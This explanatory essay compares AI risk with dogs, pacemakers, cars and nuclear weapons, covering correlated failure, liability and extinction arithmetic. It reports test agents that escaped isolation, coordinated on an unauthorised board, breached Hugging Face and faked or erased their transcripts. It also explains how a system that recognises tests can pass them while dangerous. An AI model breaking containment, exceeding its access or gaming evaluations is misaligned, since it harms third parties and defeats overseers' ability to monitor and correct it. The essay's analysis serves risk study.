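| Do failures happen independently? | Almost always | Mostly, except for design faults | Mostly, except for shared software | Often, but not in riots or wars | Often not, because copies share flaws | Probably not, if many copies are in use |
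| Length of track record | Thousands of years | Since 1958 | Over a century | All of history | A few years, with frequent new models | None |
| Does it pursue goals? | Yes, simple ones | No | No | Yes | Agents do, within their tasks | Probably |
| Can people stop it? | Usually | Yes, but the wearer may die | Yes, one car at a time | Usually, except for the most powerful | Usually, if they notice in time | Uncertain |
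| Who bears the risk? | Household, visitors and passers-by | The wearer | Users and bystanders | Everyone | Users and bystanders | Everyone |
| Who is liable? | The owner | The manufacturer or hospital | The driver, sometimes the manufacturer | The person or an employer | Often unclear | Unclear, and nobody could pay for the worst harm |

Some of these differences matter less than they seem to. AI puts bystanders at risk, which makes the risk harder to justify, but people accept cars, which also endanger bystanders, so this is little reason to predict that people will refuse AI. The fact that an AI system pursues goals is little reason either, since dogs and other people also pursue goals and people live with both. Goals matter mainly because they can weaken safeguards. A faulty brake stays faulty until a mechanic finds it, but a system that pursues a goal may find a way around whatever is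 blocking it.

New rules could, it seems, fix unclear liability. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the example of small drones. American law on them was unclear until the Federal Aviation Administration set rules in 2016, after which many more people registered drones and qualified to fly them.

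But liability makes a company careful only about damage it could pay for. Suppose a company worth $100 billion has a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of causing $10 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $10 billion a year, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $100 million a year. If it cared only about money, it would spend no more than that to remove the danger, which is a hundredth of the expected damage. Compulsory insurance wouldn't help much, because no insurer could pay $10 trillion either.

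The largest possible harm therefore matters more than who is liable for it. The likelihood of that harm depends heavily on whether many systems can fail together and whether people can stop them in time.

### How would a risk of extinction compare with road deaths?

The World Health Organization's fact sheet puts road deaths at 1.19 million a year. Averaged over the world's population, the yearly risk of dying on the roads is

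1.19 million ÷ 8.2 billion ≈ 1 in 6,900.

A 1 in 6,900 chance each year that everyone dies would cause the same number of deaths on average.

Now suppose that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction over the next 75 years, in line with the median answer in the survey of AI researchers. If the yearly risk *r* stays constant, then

1 − (1 − *r*)⁷⁵ = 5%,

which makes *r* about 1 in 1,460. In expected deaths, AI would then be nearly five times as dangerous as the world's roads. The two would be equal if the chance of extinction over 75 years were about 1.1%.

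The estimate for AI is much less reliable than the one for roads. Narayanan and Kapoor point out that insurers can work out the chance of a car accident from similar past accidents, and poker players can calculate their odds from the rules. Forecasters of an AI catastrophe have neither past cases nor a precise model, and their estimates often differ by orders of magnitude. This is a good reason to distrust the 5%, but it doesn't show that the risk is small. The true figure could be far below 1.1% or well above 5%.

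Even if road crashes and AI had the same expected deaths, those deaths would be distributed very differently. At the current rate, road crashes will almost certainly kill about 89 million people over 75 years. An extinction risk of 1 in 6,900 a year has about a 99% chance of killing nobody in that time and a 1% chance of killing everyone. Someone who cares only about her own survival has no reason to prefer either risk, because her chance of dying is the same.

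Anyone who cares about other people has good reasons to think the risk of extinction is worse than the risk of road deaths, because extinction would leave no survivors. People can learn from road deaths, and driving became much safer largely because they studied crashes and then changed cars, roads and laws. When someone dies on the road, survivors can also collect insurance, sue the driver and raise the victim's children.

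Extinction would also prevent future generations from being born. If 100 million people would otherwise be born each year for the next thousand years, that is 100 billion people, about 12 times as many as are alive now. Philosophers disagree about whether people lose anything by never existing. But even someone who thinks they lose nothing may care about leaving behind a family, a language or a body of research, and extinction would end these too.

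### What happens when many systems fail at once?

Disasters far smaller than extinction can also overwhelm the usual ways of coping with accidents. Suppose an insurer has a million customers, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing $1 million in damage. It should expect about 100 claims a year, costing a total of about $100 million. If the accidents are independent, the number of claims will almost always be between 70 and 130, so the insurer can set prices and keep enough money in reserve.

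Now suppose all the customers use the same software, which has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of failing for all of them at once. The average cost is still $100 million a year. But the insurer pays nothing in almost every year, and if the software fails, the insurer owes $1 trillion and goes bankrupt. This is correlated failure, in which many units fail together from the same cause.

A single flaw or event can also affect many of the familiar machines at once, though on a smaller scale than with AI. Hundreds of thousands of pacemakers shared the same security flaws, and one power cut stopped Waymo cars across San Francisco. Software makes this problem more common. Narayanan and Kapoor recall the worms that spread between Windows computers in the 2000s, and warn that if many products rely on the same AI model, an attacker who finds a weakness in it can exploit them all.

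In July 2026, hundreds of OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI had been testing the agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark for exploiting security flaws, and had meant to isolate them from the internet and from one another. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) describes the findings released on 26 August. METR and Redwood Research, two organisations that study risks from AI, found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged some 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 of them took part in the attack (TechCentral.ie, *Hundreds of agents went rogue in lead up to Hugging Face breach*).

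The damage seems to have been modest. According to a Hugging Face statement quoted in OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the attackers reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials that the company's services used. Hugging Face said in its own *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that it had revoked the credentials, tightened its controls, hired outside investigators and reported the attack to law enforcement.

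The number of agents involved doesn't by itself prove that their failures were correlated. If each of the 1,200 agents had an independent 58% chance of joining, about 700 would have joined, but hundreds should then join in every similar test. If each had an independent 1% chance, about 12 would have joined, and even 30 would have been very unlikely. More plausibly, the agents' choices depended on one another and on their shared situation. Many were presumably copies of the same model, and they could share what they had found. A security specialist quoted by TechCentral.ie also said that researchers had triggered the incident by setting roughly 200 impossible tasks.

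Hugging Face's defence also shows why it helps to have different systems available. Restrictions on OpenAI's and Anthropic's best models prevented the company from using them to investigate the attack, so it used Chinese models (Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*). If every model had come with the same restrictions, the company would have had no such alternative. Nvidia then launched an alliance of more than 40 companies and other organisations to develop open security tools, though Platformer regards it mostly as a lobbying effort.

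### Can people stop a system in time?

People can switch off a failing system only once they notice the failure. OpenAI missed several signs that its models were exploiting security flaws and breaking out of their test environments before they reached Hugging Face, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). Agents used two hijacked Hugging Face accounts to probe the company's servers on 13 May, nearly two months before the breach. An independent researcher, Jonas Wiedermann-Moeller, uncovered this activity months later, The Straits Times' *OpenAI’s rogue agents probed Hugging Face for weaknesses* reports. There was no evidence that the agents broke in then, but he thought catching them in May could have prevented the July attack.

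OpenAI has since promised to restrict internet access, isolate tests more strictly, monitor the models' written reasoning more closely and pause some activities when it can't quickly explain an alert. These sensible measures might have stopped the July attack, but they depend on somebody seeing the alert in time to act on it.

Having too little time to intervene may become a bigger problem as AI systems get faster. *How Can We Trust AI If We Don't Know How It Works*, an essay in Scientific American, distinguishes two ways for people to supervise AI. A person is "in the loop" if the system can only recommend an action and she has to start it, and "on the loop" if the system can act alone but she can interrupt it. According to the essay, people will have few chances to intervene when AI systems rely on other AI systems and decisions happen very quickly.

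If a system makes 100 payments a second and its supervisor needs ten seconds to notice an error and press a button, it will make 1,000 wrong payments before she stops it. A bank can limit the damage by capping the total the system may send in a minute, so that safety doesn't depend on how quickly she reacts. A cap is much less useful if the system can find another way to send money or can do irreversible harm with a single action.

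Britain could find most of its XL Bully dogs, but an AI model can be harder to withdraw because it can be copied. A company can shut down a model that runs only on its own computers, but once it has published the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), anyone can keep a copy, and no recall will remove them all.

### What does a good record show if the system keeps changing?

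A guide-dog school can learn from decades of experience because a Labrador born this year is much like one born in 1990. A new AI model may differ greatly from the one it replaces. If a company has released 20 models without a disaster, the sample that matters for the next release is 20 models, however many billions of questions they have answered. If each new model had a 14% chance of causing a disaster, the chance that all 20 would be safe is

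(1 − 0.14)²⁰ ≈ 5%.

So 20 safe models can't firmly rule out even a risk that large. This calculation is too pessimistic if each model inherits most of its behaviour from the last, and developers do reuse methods and data and correct known faults. But they also want each new model to be more capable, and the old models' records are weak evidence of how a new one will use abilities they lacked. Defibrillators, too, seem to have become less reliable for a time as manufacturers made them more complex.

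The same problem arises with a single update. Suppose that a hospital's AI has checked a million drug orders without a fatal mistake, so that its rate of fatal mistakes is probably below 3 in a million. The supplier then updates it. There is a 90% chance that the new version is as safe as the old one and a 10% chance that it makes a fatal mistake in 1 of every 1,000 orders. Taking 3 in a million as the old rate, the average risk per order becomes

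0.9 × 0.000003 + 0.1 × 0.001 ≈ 0.0001,

or 1 in 10,000, more than 30 times as high. Another million good orders before the update would hardly have reduced this figure, because nearly all of the risk comes from the chance that the update changed something important. The hospital would learn more by running the new version on old orders and then trying it in one ward.

Such tests work only if the system behaves during them as it would in ordinary use. Volkswagen sold millions of diesel cars with software that recognised official emissions tests and reduced pollution while they lasted. Researchers found the discrepancy by measuring exhaust on ordinary roads, and the company admitted the cheating in 2015. Volkswagen's engineers programmed this behaviour deliberately, but an AI system could learn something similar without anyone intending it if its training rewards good behaviour mainly when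 someone is checking.

If 100 of 1,000 systems are dangerous, a test that catches 90 of them and passes all the safe ones leaves 910 systems, of which 10, or about 1%, are dangerous. But if 80 of the dangerous systems recognise the test and behave well, and the test catches 18 of the other 20, then 982 systems pass and 82 of them are dangerous. Passing the test would then reduce the chance that a system is dangerous only from 10% to about 8%.

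The agents in the July incident tried to hide or erase evidence of their actions, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 700 AI agents exchanged thousands of messages in Hugging Face hack* (2026). They had also worked out how to fake, edit or delete transcripts of what they did. This doesn't show that they wanted to harm anyone. Fortune (2026) reports OpenAI's statement that the models had acted only "in pursuit of solving the evaluation problem", and Hugging Face's chief executive saw no malicious intent on OpenAI's part. But a hospital that judges an AI system's safety by the system's own logs would have a serious problem if the system could change them.

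Investigators can still learn a lot from such failures if they get enough access. METR wants independent researchers to be able to run the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour (The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*). Researchers could also remove parts of the training data to see whether the behaviour disappears. Such investigations could help explain AI failures, as crash investigations did for the 737 MAX, but the cause may be harder to find in a model's training than in a faulty sensor.

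### Could AI be a normal technology?

Narayanan and Kapoor expect people to manage AI much as they managed electricity and the internet. They don't think its effects will be small, but they expect them to take decades, because businesses have to build useful products around AI and then reorganise their work. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they add that they didn't mean "normal" to trivialise the task of adapting.

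"AI as Normal Technology" argues that adoption is slowest where mistakes can kill. One example is a tool from the health-software company Epic that was supposed to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in the company's own tests, partly because one of its clues was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics. In hospitals, it missed two-thirds of cases. Driverless cars took more than two decades to develop because companies could expand their road tests only gradually. If powerful AI has to pass similarly gradual tests before anyone lets it run a hospital or a power grid, most of its failures should be small enough to correct.

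Narayanan and Kapoor also think that ordinary safety practice offers many ways to control AI without checking everything it does. Engineers can limit what a system has access to, make its actions reversible and have it stop automatically when something looks wrong. Stock exchanges adopted new automatic halts after the Flash Crash of 2010, in which high-speed trading programs are thought to have played a part. A system might only pretend to be safe, but they call deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one. Developers can examine a model's internal workings, which no employer can do with a job applicant.

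The Hugging Face breach gives mixed support to Narayanan and Kapoor's view. The damage was limited, and the response was largely ordinary security work. But they expected risks to come mainly from putting AI to use, whereas these agents did harm while OpenAI was still testing them. Slow adoption by hospitals and banks doesn't protect against harm during testing. They had also argued that a robot that stole paperclips to carry out an order quickly would be shut down and redesigned immediately, yet OpenAI didn't act on several warnings.

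In the 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Kapoor and Narayanan grant that attackers don't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. They don't expect a smooth transition by default, and say that poorly defended schools, hospitals and power grids will be at real risk. They still prefer strengthening these defences to restricting which models companies may release. For years, software has been better than people at finding some security flaws, and it became one of defenders' main tools because they could use it too. But hospitals can't repair flaws as soon as someone finds them.

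Critics doubt that past technologies are a good guide to AI. AI Futures Project's *AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly and that people can control it without making its goals match theirs. *AI Is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI could differ from earlier technologies even if its effects arrive gradually at first. That seems right, but a gradual start would still give people time to find faults before they depended on the systems.

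In catastrophic misalignment, an advanced AI acts against its makers' or users' intentions with disastrous results. Narayanan and Kapoor call this a speculative risk and compare it with the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was always going to either hit or miss, and further measurements settled which. Research might likewise show that the risk from misalignment is zero. But the astronomers had seven years to find out, and nobody could make the asteroid arrive sooner. Companies, by contrast, may build powerful AI before researchers know whether it is safe.

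### What would it cost to refuse AI?

As Bostrom argues, refusing AI could also lead to deaths. About 60 million people die every year. An extinction risk of 1 in 1,460 equals about 5.6 million expected deaths a year, so AI that prevented a little over 9% of all deaths each year would offset that risk. A system that greatly sped up medical research might conceivably do that. This comparison favors AI because many of the people saved would be old, while extinction would also kill everyone with most of their lives ahead of them, and because it leaves out future generations.

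An AI can save lives without being capable of causing human extinction. A program that spots tumours or steers a taxi doesn't need the ability to break into computers or copy itself. If most of the medical benefits came from such limited programs, people could have those benefits without accepting a risk of extinction. The choice would be much harder if only a very capable general system could find cures, because refusing the risk would then mean giving up the cures or waiting longer for them.

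### When are the familiar cases good guides?

Comparisons with dogs, pacemakers, cars and strangers remain useful for AI as long as one failure can harm only a limited number of people and other systems keep working. People must also be able to notice the failure and switch the AI off without causing greater harm. New versions must behave enough like old ones for tests and past experience to help predict their behavior.

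A driverless taxi comes close to meeting these conditions. It can kill a few people in a crash, its company can take it off the road, and its passengers can travel some other way. A coding agent that can edit only a copy of a program is a bit like a working dog on a lead. The comparison would fail if the same agent could run commands on a company's live systems without supervision.

The number of users who share a machine can also matter. Suppose ten different prescription checkers each serve about 100 hospitals. If one checker has a fatal fault, the other 900 or so hospitals can take urgent patients and lend staff. For each hospital, the checker is then much like a pacemaker that needs regular monitoring. If all 1,000 hospitals use the same checker, one fault can affect them all at once, and no hospital has help to spare. A manager who looks only at her own hospital would not see this difference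 until the fault appeared.

None of these ordinary cases is a good guide to a system that could kill billions of people and that nobody could reliably stop. The nearest precedent is nuclear weapons in the hands of other people. No country has used one in war since 1945, but 81 years without a nuclear war can't firmly rule out a yearly risk of as much as 3.6%, since

(1 − 0.036)⁸¹ ≈ 5%.

People still live with the danger of nuclear weapons, although governments developed the first ones in secret and asked hardly anyone. Many people would prefer a world without these weapons, but a country that gave up its own would still face its rivals'. Governments keep them largely for this reason. The precedent suggests that people could end up living with a catastrophic risk from AI without ever having found it acceptable.
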